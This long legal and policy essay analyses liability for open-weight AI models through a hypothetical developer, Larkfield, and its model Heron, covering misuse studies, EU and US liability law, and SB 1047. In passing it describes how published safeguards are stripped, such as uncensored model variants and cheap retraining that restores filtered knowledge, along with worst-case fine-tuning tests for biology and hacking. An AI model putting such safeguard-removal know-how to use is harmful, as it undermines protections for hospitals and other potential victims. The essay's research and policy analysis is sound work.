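| Incident reports | Some of the misuse that did visible damage | Failed attempts, unnoticed harm, and attacks that nobody traced to a model |

Tse and colleagues, who include staff of Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, suggest some indirect ways for a developer to learn about downloaded copies. A developer that also hosts a similar model can study how people abuse it and infer what they do with the downloaded copies. It can also embed an identifying mark in the weights to help it recognise modified versions, though such marks are harder to preserve once people have the weights. Tse and colleagues accept that the developer still can't see what users are doing. The comparison with a hosted model probably also understates misuse,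 because criminals who can choose between a monitored service and a private copy will prefer the private copy.

Some private use is visible by accident. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day scan of the internet that found 175,000 computers in 130 countries whose owners had left their AI models open to outsiders. The researchers could read the standing instructions given to roughly a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harm. But a scan like this misses anyone who secures their computer, as a competent criminal would. Counting instructions also doesn't show how often anyone acted on them.

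### A hundred trillion tokens of traffic

The largest study of how people use open models, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), relies on traffic through a hosting service. The service, OpenRouter, passes its customers' requests to hundreds of open-weight and closed models. *State of AI* analysed records of billions of these requests, totalling more than 100 trillion tokens. Most of the analysis covers the 13 months to November 2025. By the end of that period, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. Roleplay, a category that includes interactive stories, games and adult material, made up about 52% of the open-model tokens, and programming another 15–20%.

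OpenRouter used an automated classifier to sort about 0.25% of prompts by subject, reading at most the first 1,000 characters of each. These prompts came only from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, and the researchers never saw the text of any prompt.

The study's main bias is that it covers only people who send requests through OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, so hosting services can't see much of their use. The sample of prompts is even more selective, since someone planning a crime has good reason to decline the discount.

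Even a perfect sample would not show a court what share of use is lawful, because the study's categories describe a request's subject, not whether it is lawful. "Programming" would cover both Carl's program for breaking into the hospital and a student's homework. The study also measures tokens, not requests. Programming requests are three to four times as long as general ones, so they make up a larger share of tokens than of requests.

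Larkfield could still use a study like this to show that people use open models for a great deal of ordinary work and play. That would more than satisfy the Betamax rule, but a court could not tell from the study whether the unlawful share was 1% or 20%.

### Public copies without safeguards

People can remove the safeguards in published weights, and many publish the modified versions. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by 10a Labs, attempts to count these versions. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, and checked everything that 15 prolific modifiers had posted. It found 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026 and sorted them with GPT-5. Among them were 3,471 original models without safeguards and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers.

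They then searched GitHub for software built on such models and found 1,643 applications. They classed 411 of these, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking and fraud. They called the rest "ambiguous", meaning people could use them for good or ill.

This study is biased in the opposite direction from the OpenRouter one. The researchers searched for models without safeguards, so their figures don't measure what share of all open-weight models or uses is harmful. The 25% is a share of applications that already use a model without safeguards. 10a Labs also reports no separate category for plainly lawful applications, although 37% of the total were general chatbots, some of which probably just write rude stories. The search also missed people who modify models but avoid the usual vocabulary or share their work privately.

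Two of the findings are useful despite the bias. Modifiers published about 89 original models a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. Larkfield could therefore start failing a usage-mix test within months if the test counted all of Heron's versions. The repackaged copies are also stored in other people's accounts and on other sites, so a model remains available after its modifier deletes it.

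### A lawful share of 99.99%

Suppose a court somehow obtained a complete record of Heron's one million uses. In 100 of them, someone attempted serious harm. One attempt succeeded and caused $500 million in damage. The other 999,900 uses were lawful.

Lawful share = 999,900 ÷ 1,000,000 = 99.99%

Average harm = $500,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = $500 per use

Almost any usage-mix test would clear Heron on these figures. Yet few people would pay $500 for one answer from a chatbot, so the damage may well exceed everything that the lawful users gained. The average harm depends on how often people attempt harm, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does:

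0.01% × 1% × $500,000,000 = $500

A share-based test counts the 0.01% but ignores how much harm those uses do. Suppose half the uses of a rival model, Wren, unlawfully copy song lyrics, and each of these costs the songwriters $1. Wren's average harm is then 50 cents per use. Wren would fail the test and Heron would pass, although Heron does a thousand times as much harm per use.

The test would also be a poor guide to safeguards for Larkfield. If Larkfield made the one successful attack fail, the average harm would fall from $500 to zero, but the lawful share would stay at 99.99% because the attempt would still count as unlawful. If it instead discouraged the 99 people whose attempts would have failed anyway, the share would rise to 99.9999% and the damage would be the same.

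The $500 alone doesn't settle how to judge Heron, because some of the damage might have happened without it. If Carl had an 80% chance of doing the same thing with another model, Heron added only $100 of damage per use. The benefits can also be as concentrated as the harms. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. One such use could be worth more than a million letters. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic also quoted there, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

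A court that wanted to consider severity would also find that past use is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose the successes are independent and each costs $500 million. After one success in a million uses, the usual 95% confidence interval for the expected number per million runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the true average harm could be anywhere from about $13 to $2,800 per use. A developer with no disasters on its record can't be confident that the average is low either, since a million uses without a success are consistent with an average harm of up to about $1,500 per use. Somebody would have to test Heron itself to find out how much damage it could do.

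### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind in 2025 before it released gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. Developers had usually checked before release whether a model would refuse dangerous requests, which reveals little about a model that other people can alter. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training methods to produce one version specialised in biology and another in hacking, neither of which OpenAI released.

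They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models did about equally well on average.

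The hacking version scored below o3 on every test. On simulated computer networks, which are closer to real attacks than puzzles are, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either field.

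The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models that were already available, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological risk but would not greatly advance what open models could do.

This was a better test than counting refusals, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models. But the study has several weaknesses as evidence. Most of the biology tests use harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same treatment, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. They also say that more training data or better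 software around the model might have produced stronger results. And OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, chose most of the tests and made the release decision.

The result can also become outdated, because a worst-case test measures what people can get out of a model with current methods, and the weights stay in circulation as methods improve. If the hospital sued Larkfield over an attack that happened three years after Heron's release, a test from release day would be good evidence of what Larkfield knew then but weaker evidence of what Heron could do by the time of the attack.

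A worst-case test can show that a model is dangerous, but a court applying a safer-design test would also need evidence that Larkfield could have made a safer one. To get that evidence, somebody has to build two versions and compare them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Deep Ignorance*. Most safeguards teach a finished model to withhold dangerous knowledge, but these researchers, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to prevent the model from learning it. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on an ordinary collection of text and others on the same collection without documents related to biological weapons.

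In the fullest version of their filter, a program flagged documents that contained at least two words from a list, and a small AI model then read those documents and selected which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary one on questions about dangerous biology, and about as well on other subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Harmless further training, such as a business might do on its own documents, did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid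 the other safeguards the researchers tested.

The questions tested factual knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one, and the models were far smaller than the leading open-weight models. When the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find that information could also read it without the model's help. But a capable model might still explain it or apply it to a practical problem.

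Removing only some of the hazardous material from a model's training data may have little effect on what the model can do. OpenAI filtered some of this material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two models did about equally well in biology. If a developer says that it "filtered the training data", a court would therefore want to know how much it removed and what difference that made.

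In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing individual words and phrases from training data with removing whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. When they removed words and phrases, the largest model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, that fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the most dangerous models are large.

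Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, also found that filtering worked better in larger models. They studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, and filtered out viral proteins. But training the models on the missing data restored almost all the lost ability, and cost about $80 for the largest model. They also calculated that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would take less than $100 of computing. That estimate assumes that the person already has suitable text and knows how to train a model, which not every wrongdoer does.

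So filtering is more durable than the alternatives, but an expert can still reverse it cheaply. The attacker OpenAI imagined could afford to do so thousands of times. The expert could also publish the restored model for others to use. Filtering mainly stops people who use Heron without modifying it and those who lack the text that was filtered out.

That may be enough to justify it. If training Heron cost $50 million and filtering added 0.83%, the figure O'Brien and colleagues estimate for the AI model in their second stage, Larkfield would have paid about $415,000 for the filter. If the $500 million harm depended on knowledge that the filter removes, a chance of about 1 in 1,200 of preventing that harm would be enough to justify the price. The calculation leaves out what lawful users lose. A virologist might find the filtered Heron useless, and the hospital would too if Larkfield removed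 medicine itself, as Rathi and Radford did in their experiment.

The case for filtering is much weaker for the attack on the hospital. A defender needs to know how attackers break into a network, and a programmer who wants to write secure code needs to know what insecure code looks like. OpenAI's study also suggests that skill at hacking depends on more than knowledge of it. When the altered gpt-oss failed at hacking, it was mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches too soon. A model without these faults will be better at hacking even if it has learned nothing new about the subject, and better at the work that honest customers want. Tse and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know which training texts lead to which abilities. The hospital would therefore struggle to identify a version of Heron that was equally useful but less dangerous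 in Carl's hands.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Whether Heron adds to the danger depends partly on what else is available. Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Their results range from about four to ten months, depending on the subject and the test.

The estimate of four to seven months for hacking comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*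 (2026) that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of a closed model from February 2026.

More recent figures don't show the gap continuing to close. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, listed GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, as six to seven months behind. For general ability, Epoch AI calculated an average gap of four months since January 2026. But *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 sets of tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests may be the better guide.

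The fair way to judge whether Heron added anything is to compare it with other open-weight models. If Carl could have downloaded GLM-5.3 and done equally well, withholding Heron would not have protected anyone. Larkfield might also argue that closed models could already do what Carl did, but that argument is weak because a company that hosts a model can block requests and close accounts.

However, every developer can defend its release by pointing to models that others have released. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually make open models dangerous even if no single release makes a clear difference. They therefore want developers to consider the total danger as well as the danger that each release adds.

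The gap also gives defenders time to prepare, and a developer can lengthen it by releasing a model in stages. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, then others gained access through Z.ai's service, and the company published the weights last. During a similar hosted period, Larkfield could see real prompts and let suppliers of hospital software look for weaknesses before criminals had their own copies.

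Staged release helps only if the fixes reach the people who need them. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks when the browser's makers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

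## Product liability under the EU directive and the US AI LEAD Act

The Betamax rule concerns only what a product can lawfully do, so a court applying it would have no reason to consider whether Larkfield could have trained Heron more safely or released it in stages. In a product liability case, the court considers whether the product was defective. A car whose fuel tank catches fire in minor collisions has many lawful uses, but its maker must still compensate the people burned. The European Union has extended this kind of liability to software, and a US Senate bill would create a federal version for AI systems.

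### Design defects and reasonable alternatives

A product has a design defect if the maker built it as planned but the plan was unsafe. Courts use two main tests to identify such defects. Under a consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under a risk-utility test, the claimant normally has to identify a reasonable alternative design. Anderson writes that Menell and Nimmer, the Betamax rule's main academic critics, would have the court ask whether the alternative was feasible when the maker produced the product and whether the reduction in harm would outweigh the loss of usefulness.

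Suppose Ben's former classmate argues that Larkfield should have removed nude pictures from Heron's training data. The work would have cost $300,000, and medical illustrators and other lawful users would have lost $1 million worth of usefulness. Without the change, people use Heron to make abusive pictures of 2,000 victims, and the court values the harm at $10,000 each, or $20 million in all. If the change would have prevented 10% of that harm, its benefit is:

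10% × $20,000,000 = $2,000,000

This benefit is more than the $1.3 million cost, so the alternative was reasonable and Heron is defective. But users might be able to restore the missing ability so easily that the change would have prevented only 2% of the harm. The benefit would then be $400,000, less than the cost, and Heron would not be defective, even though its victims suffered the same harm.

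This calculation counts lawful use of Heron only to the extent that the safer design would have interfered with it, regardless of what share of Heron's use is lawful.

### Free weights under the EU directive

Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people whom its defective product harms, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive covers products that reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products released after that date, but *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) added the 9th itself. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs earlier products.

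The new directive expressly includes software in its definition of a product. Its preamble, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, states that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, but that information and "the mere source code of software" are not products. Larkfield could argue that Heron's weights are only information, because they are a list of numbers that does nothing until someone loads it into a program. The classmate would reply that people run weights instead of reading them. She has the better argument, particularly because Larkfield also supplies a filter program, but no court has had the chance to decide the point.

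The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". An open-weight model might not qualify as free and open-source software, which the preamble describes as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and pass on. Most open-weight developers keep their training code and data private, and some forbid certain uses in their licences.

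If Heron does qualify, Larkfield must still show that it acted outside a commercial activity. Charging nothing is not enough, because the directive covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge". A university laboratory that posts its weights on a public site and sells nothing should be exempt. Larkfield gives Heron away but sells access to it on its own computers and charges companies for help installing it. The classmate could argue that the free download advertises those services. Larkfield could reply that, according to the preamble, putting free software on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it to the market. But the preamble makes an exception for commercial activity, so this would not settle whether the release was commercial. Larkfield would probably lose, because its paid staff built Heron and the release brings in customers.

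A company that earns its income from something less closely related, such as computer chips, has a better argument for the exemption, but it may be giving models away because people who run them need chips. The directive does not define commercial activity, so judges will have to decide how close the connection must be. A developer could also lose the exemption by collecting personal data. According to a chart by the IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, supplying software in exchange for such data sometimes counts as commercial. If the university made people register before downloading and then used their details for marketing, it could become liable for a model it gave away.

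Suppose a company builds the university's exempt model into an app for people who care for elderly relatives, and the model recommends a dangerous dose. The company is liable for the whole app, including the parts it did not make. The directive does not apply to the university, so the company cannot use it to recover what it pays. This is sensible because the company chose the model, knew what the app was for and could have tested it on questions about doses.

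If the company had used Heron instead, and Larkfield had supplied it commercially, the injured person could sue both the company and Larkfield. Larkfield could not rely on a licence that offers Heron "as is", because no contract can limit an injured person's rights under the directive.

### Injuries from a criminal's use of the model

Under the EU directive, a manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced because a third party's act also helped cause the injury. If a hacker exploits a flaw in a heating controller and starts a fire, the controller's maker is still liable for all the damage the directive covers.

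Carl's attack on the hospital is different because Heron did not malfunction when it wrote the code he asked for. A patient injured because the emergency ward had to close could rely on the third-party rule only after proving that Heron was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The court would have to consider Heron's "reasonably foreseeable use", and everyone who publishes a capable model can foresee some crime. But people do not expect a general tool to be useless to criminals. Her case would be much stronger if Larkfield had left out a precaution that most similar developers take.

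The classmate may have an easier route, because under the directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. She could argue that the new EU ban on systems that make intimate images is such a rule, and that Larkfield broke it by marketing Heron without reasonable safety measures.

Once they had shown that their claims were plausible, both women could ask the court to order Larkfield to hand over evidence, including its pre-release test results. If Larkfield refused, the court would presume a defect. The court would also have to presume one if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and the claimant showed that a defect was likely. Larkfield could try to rebut either presumption.

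Under the directive, the patient could recover for her injury. The classmate could recover for psychological harm that doctors recognise as a medical condition, but not for ordinary distress or damage to her reputation. The hospital could not claim, because only natural persons can. Its losses, which may be the largest, would fall under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

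### Modifications and the manufacturer's control

Under the EU directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. A company that removed Heron's refusals and sold the modified model could therefore be liable for it. A hobbyist who gave the same model away might be exempt, leaving an injured person with a claim only against Larkfield.

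Larkfield would argue that the defect did not exist when it published Heron. That is normally a good defence, but the directive's definitions could weaken it in three ways.

A change is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. Open licences usually give everyone permission to modify the model. If that permission counts as consent, Larkfield could be liable for changes made by people it does not know. A court could avoid this result by requiring consent to the particular change, and it probably should. Otherwise a developer could protect itself by forbidding all modification in a licence it could not enforce.

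Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it in its first risk assessment. Any developer that competently assesses an open-weight model will foresee that people will remove its refusals. That developer might therefore find it harder to pass responsibility to the modifier than one that overlooked the risk.

A manufacturer also keeps control of a product if it can supply updates, and may then be liable for failing to provide the ones needed for safety. A phone maker can send a fix to every phone, while Larkfield can only post a better file and hope that people download it. If posting a file counts as being able to supply an update, Larkfield would at least have to post one when it learned of a serious flaw. That duty is reasonable, but it would not help much against Carl, because he does not want a safer copy.

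Claims under the directive normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, so liability for a model does not last forever, even if nobody can recall the model. A substantially modified version starts a new ten-year period.

### The AI LEAD Act's four grounds

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill's findings refer to teenagers who died after using chatbots, so its sponsors were mainly concerned with products that hurt their own users. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the sponsors based the bill partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. The bill would let people sue a developer in federal court on four grounds.

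| Ground | What the claimant must prove | A possible claim against Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Larkfield skipped a cheap step in cleaning the training data |
| Inadequate warning | The developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, and a reasonable warning would have reduced it | Larkfield did not tell app makers that Heron's refusals are easy to remove |
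| Broken promise | The product did not match a specific statement by the developer | Larkfield advertised a filter that nobody could disable |
| Strict liability | The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner" | Heron was unreasonably dangerous, however careful Larkfield had been |

On every ground, the claimant must also prove that the failure or defect was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause connected closely enough to the harm to support legal liability.

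The bill defines design to include the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning, so a court could examine nearly everything that Larkfield did before release. The claimant does not need to prove an alternative design if the actual one was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill also appears to have a drafting gap, because the requirement to prove an alternative design refers to careless design but not to strict liability. A claimant could argue that strict liability applies without proof of carelessness or a safer design. Judges would probably still want to hear about alternatives, since it is hard to call a design unreasonably dangerous without comparing it to something.

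The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. As of June 2026, BillTrack50 listed no later action, and in late August PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, but similar proposals are likely. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing AI legislation that covers company liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a House draft, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm. For open-weight models, the draft's effect would depend largely on whether an agent that someone else builds on Heron counts as Larkfield's.

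Some state legislators have followed the same pattern. Two Illinois bills, the *AI Product Liability Act* (2026) and the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), would each make developers liable for defective design and treat certain people who modify or misuse a system as developers too.

### Open weights under the AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act has no exemption for free or open-source models. The university laboratory could be sued on the same four grounds as Larkfield, but it would have no income from the model to pay for a lawyer.

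The bill covers more kinds of harm than the EU directive does, including emotional distress and damage to finances or reputation. The classmate could therefore claim for what she suffered even without a medical diagnosis. A hospital that is a corporation might have to rely on state law, because the bill's list of who may sue includes only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers. The sponsors may not have meant this, since one section is headed "Developer liability for harm to business or consumer".

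Under the bill, a deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system. A deployer is liable as a developer if he substantially modifies the system, or intentionally misuses it and the misuse causes the harm. Carl plainly meets the second condition. But the hospital may never find him, so its lawyers and the patient's would seek damages from Larkfield.

Larkfield could not easily blame whoever removed Heron's refusals. Under the bill, it has a defence to strict liability only if a substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm, and changes that the developer authorised or "reasonably anticipated" do not count. The removal of refusals is too predictable to qualify, as under the EU directive. Larkfield would do better to argue that Carl's crime, not Heron's design, was the proximate cause. It could also point out that researchers have not yet found a way to make a model much worse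 at hacking without making it worse at honest programming. The claim over abusive images is stronger, because the classmate can name a specific precaution.

Larkfield should also state Heron's intended use. If a developer does not specify one, a court would infer it from the developer's target market and how the developer distributed the product. A general release with no stated purpose might make almost any use look intended, and a deployer does not misuse a product by using it as its developer intended.

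The AI LEAD Act could have its greatest effect on businesses that use other people's models. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, a deployer "may be held liable to the same extent". For example, if a clinic in Ohio ran a Chinese open-weight model that gave a patient dangerous advice, and the patient could not sue the Chinese company, she could sue the clinic as if it had trained the model. The clinic could seek repayment from the developer, but would have the same difficulty reaching it. If the developer were a solvent American company already party to the case, the court would have to dismiss the clinic from the case unless the clinic had modified or misused the model.

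Because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, this rule would push American businesses towards hosted models from large American companies and make them wary of small American laboratories that might go bankrupt. There is a good reason for the rule: the patient needs somebody to sue, and the clinic at least chose the model. But a clinic cannot inspect a model's training data, so holding the clinic liable for choosing and testing the model carelessly would be fairer than holding it liable for every defect in the developer's work.

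Foreign developers would also have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, and the attorney general could ask a court to bar developers without one from deploying their systems there. That threat would have little effect on a company in Hangzhou that had already posted its weights.

The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm and the developer's conduct came earlier. The National Law Review notes that this raises concerns about due process and fairness, which are especially serious for open weights. A developer could improve a hosted model while Congress debated the bill, but Larkfield could be liable for copies of a model that it published years earlier and cannot change.

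### From the Betamax to available design and process choices

Menell and Nimmer think, partly on historical grounds, that the Supreme Court should have compared the Betamax to safer recorders. As Anderson recounts, they found that judges recognised copyright's roots in tort as early as 1869, and they argue that the 1976 Copyright Act drew on patent law only for particular provisions, not for secondary liability.

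They think Sony would still have won, because the feasible alternatives would have seriously inconvenienced lawful users and hardly benefited the studios. A recorder that broadcasters could block, for example, might have stopped viewers from recording programs to watch later. Their approach would make more difference for a product like Grokster's software, because a court would ask how much infringement a filter would have stopped and how much lawful sharing it would have blocked by mistake.

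Anderson's own version, "RAD-plus", also covers a supplier's policies and processes. A developer would be liable for contributory infringement if it could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable design, policy or process, and if omitting it made the product too prone to infringement. The omission could be by any earlier business in the chain of distribution, so a studio suing over an app built on Heron could examine what Larkfield did. In a stricter version, regulators could penalise a developer for falling below acceptable standards even if nobody had alleged an infringement.

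In return, Anderson suggests that Congress could give developers who take reasonable precautions some protection from vicarious liability. This would appeal to companies that host their models, but it would help Larkfield little because Larkfield faces almost no vicarious liability. Anderson accepts that the proposal would affect open-source developers whom the current rules mostly protect.

He thought judges were more likely than Congress to adopt the proposal, but he was writing in 2025, before *Cox*. Since that decision, the proposal has needed an act of Congress, at least for copyright. State judges deciding the classmate's claim don't need one if they accept that Heron is a product, because reasonable alternative design is already part of product liability law in many states.

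### Hindsight, cost and changing techniques

After a disaster, nearly any precaution a developer left out will seem obvious. The AI LEAD Act and the EU directive both offer some protection against this hindsight. Under the bill, a claimant who alleges careless design must prove that the developer could have adopted the safer design when it distributed the product. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one comes out, so the release of a safer Heron 2 would not by itself prove that Heron was defective. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries may remove this defence for some products.

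These rules set the date a court uses, but jurors will still know what happened afterwards. Larkfield's best protection is a written record, made before release, of the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. That record could also be used as evidence of carelessness if Larkfield rejected a good alternative to save a week.

A more serious objection is that the cost of liability could discourage AI development. Anderson concedes that his proposal carries this risk, but replies that it may be overstated because the leading companies have so much capital. That is a fair answer for OpenAI or Meta, but not for university laboratories or hobbyists, who are the most likely to stop publishing if one lawsuit could ruin them. The EU directive deals with this better than the AI LEAD Act would, because it exempts free software supplied outside commerce while leaving the businesses that build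 on it liable.

Cost is also a problem for claimants, because proving that a differently trained Heron would have been safer and equally useful might require an expert to train one, which no injured patient could afford. The patient would have to rely on experiments with smaller models and on Larkfield's own test results. Anderson worries about the secrecy of AI companies, but secrecy is less of an obstacle here because the patient's expert can at least download Heron and examine it. The training data would usually remain private unless a judge ordered Larkfield to disclose it.

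The third objection is that AI methods change too quickly for a court to say what was reasonable in a given month. Anderson replies that a fixed list of duties would become outdated even sooner, and gives the example of the conditions Congress set for online services in 1998 without AI in mind. A flexible standard can rise as methods improve. But a developer has to choose a training method months before release, and a method from a promising paper may not work on a larger model. A court could allow for this by counting only methods that someone had shown to work on a comparable model before the developer had to commit to its design.

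A flexible standard might also discourage people from inventing safeguards, since a court could later require everyone to use them. Anderson thinks this worry is stronger in copyright than elsewhere, because car buyers want safe cars, while some users would prefer a model that infringes. The strength of the worry also depends partly on who invents the safeguards. A non-profit laboratory, a government institute and a university produced the *Deep Ignorance* research on filtering, and none of them has reason to fear a court requiring Larkfield to use it.

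## Bills on serious misuse in California, Texas and the US Senate

Product liability law can cover injuries of any size, but legislators have also proposed narrower rules for cases where somebody uses someone else's model to do serious harm. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have imposed a duty of reasonable care, but the governor vetoed it. Texas now penalises developers only for harms they intended. In the US Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy want to extend the federal hacking law to developers that omit reasonable safeguards.

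To compare these rules, suppose Carl joins a gang that uses modified copies of Heron to lock the files of 40 hospitals. Each hospital loses $12.5 million, for a total of $500 million. Larkfield had rejected a plan to host Heron for two weeks before publishing it, which would have let suppliers of hospital software use it to look for weaknesses. The trial would have cost little, and the suppliers would have fixed the flaw that the gang later used.

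### California's duty of reasonable care

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied only to very large models, those whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. If Heron had cost $50 million to train, as in an earlier example, Larkfield would have had no duties under the bill. If Larkfield had instead spent $120 million on 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the bill would have covered Heron.

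The developer of a covered model had to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or "materially enable" a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. The 40 hospitals' losses barely reach $500 million, and only if a court treats the attacks as one series. The harm that Ben's pictures did to his former classmate would not qualify, however serious it was.

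SB 1047 adopted the second reading of the design test, which asks whether a safer design was feasible, and extended it to testing and release. Larkfield would have had to write a safety protocol, test Heron before release and withhold it if an unreasonable risk remained. A court could have compared that protocol with those of similar developers. Heron's many lawful uses would not have been a defence, and Larkfield would probably have lost because it had rejected a cheap trial that would have prevented the attacks.

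Only the state attorney general could have enforced this duty. The penalty for a first violation was at most 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, which for Larkfield would be $12 million. The hospitals could not have sued under the bill, but it left their ordinary negligence claims intact.

The bill also limited a developer's usual excuse that similar models were already available. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than covered models. Larkfield could have pointed to a textbook that explained the same attack, but not to a rival's model of the same size.

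### Modified copies and the shutdown duty

Under SB 1047, the original developer's duty extended to modified copies. Responsibility passed to a modifier only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. At the price Larkfield paid for computing, that many operations would cost:

$120 million × (3 × 10²⁵) ÷ (2 × 10²⁶) = $18 million

Removing a model's refusals costs a tiny fraction of that, so Larkfield would have remained responsible for the gang's copies.

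Spending is a crude way to assign responsibility, because a cheap change can be more dangerous than an expensive one. A criminal who spent $5 million turning Heron into a hacking tool would have had no duties under the bill, although he could go to prison under other laws. But someone who makes a cheap change relies mostly on what the original developer built, and the developer can foresee such changes and test for them. SB 1047 would have required the safety protocol to address modifications made after training. OpenAI tested for such modifications when it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. Larkfield would also have had to take only reasonable care, so it would not have been liable for every modified copy that did harm.

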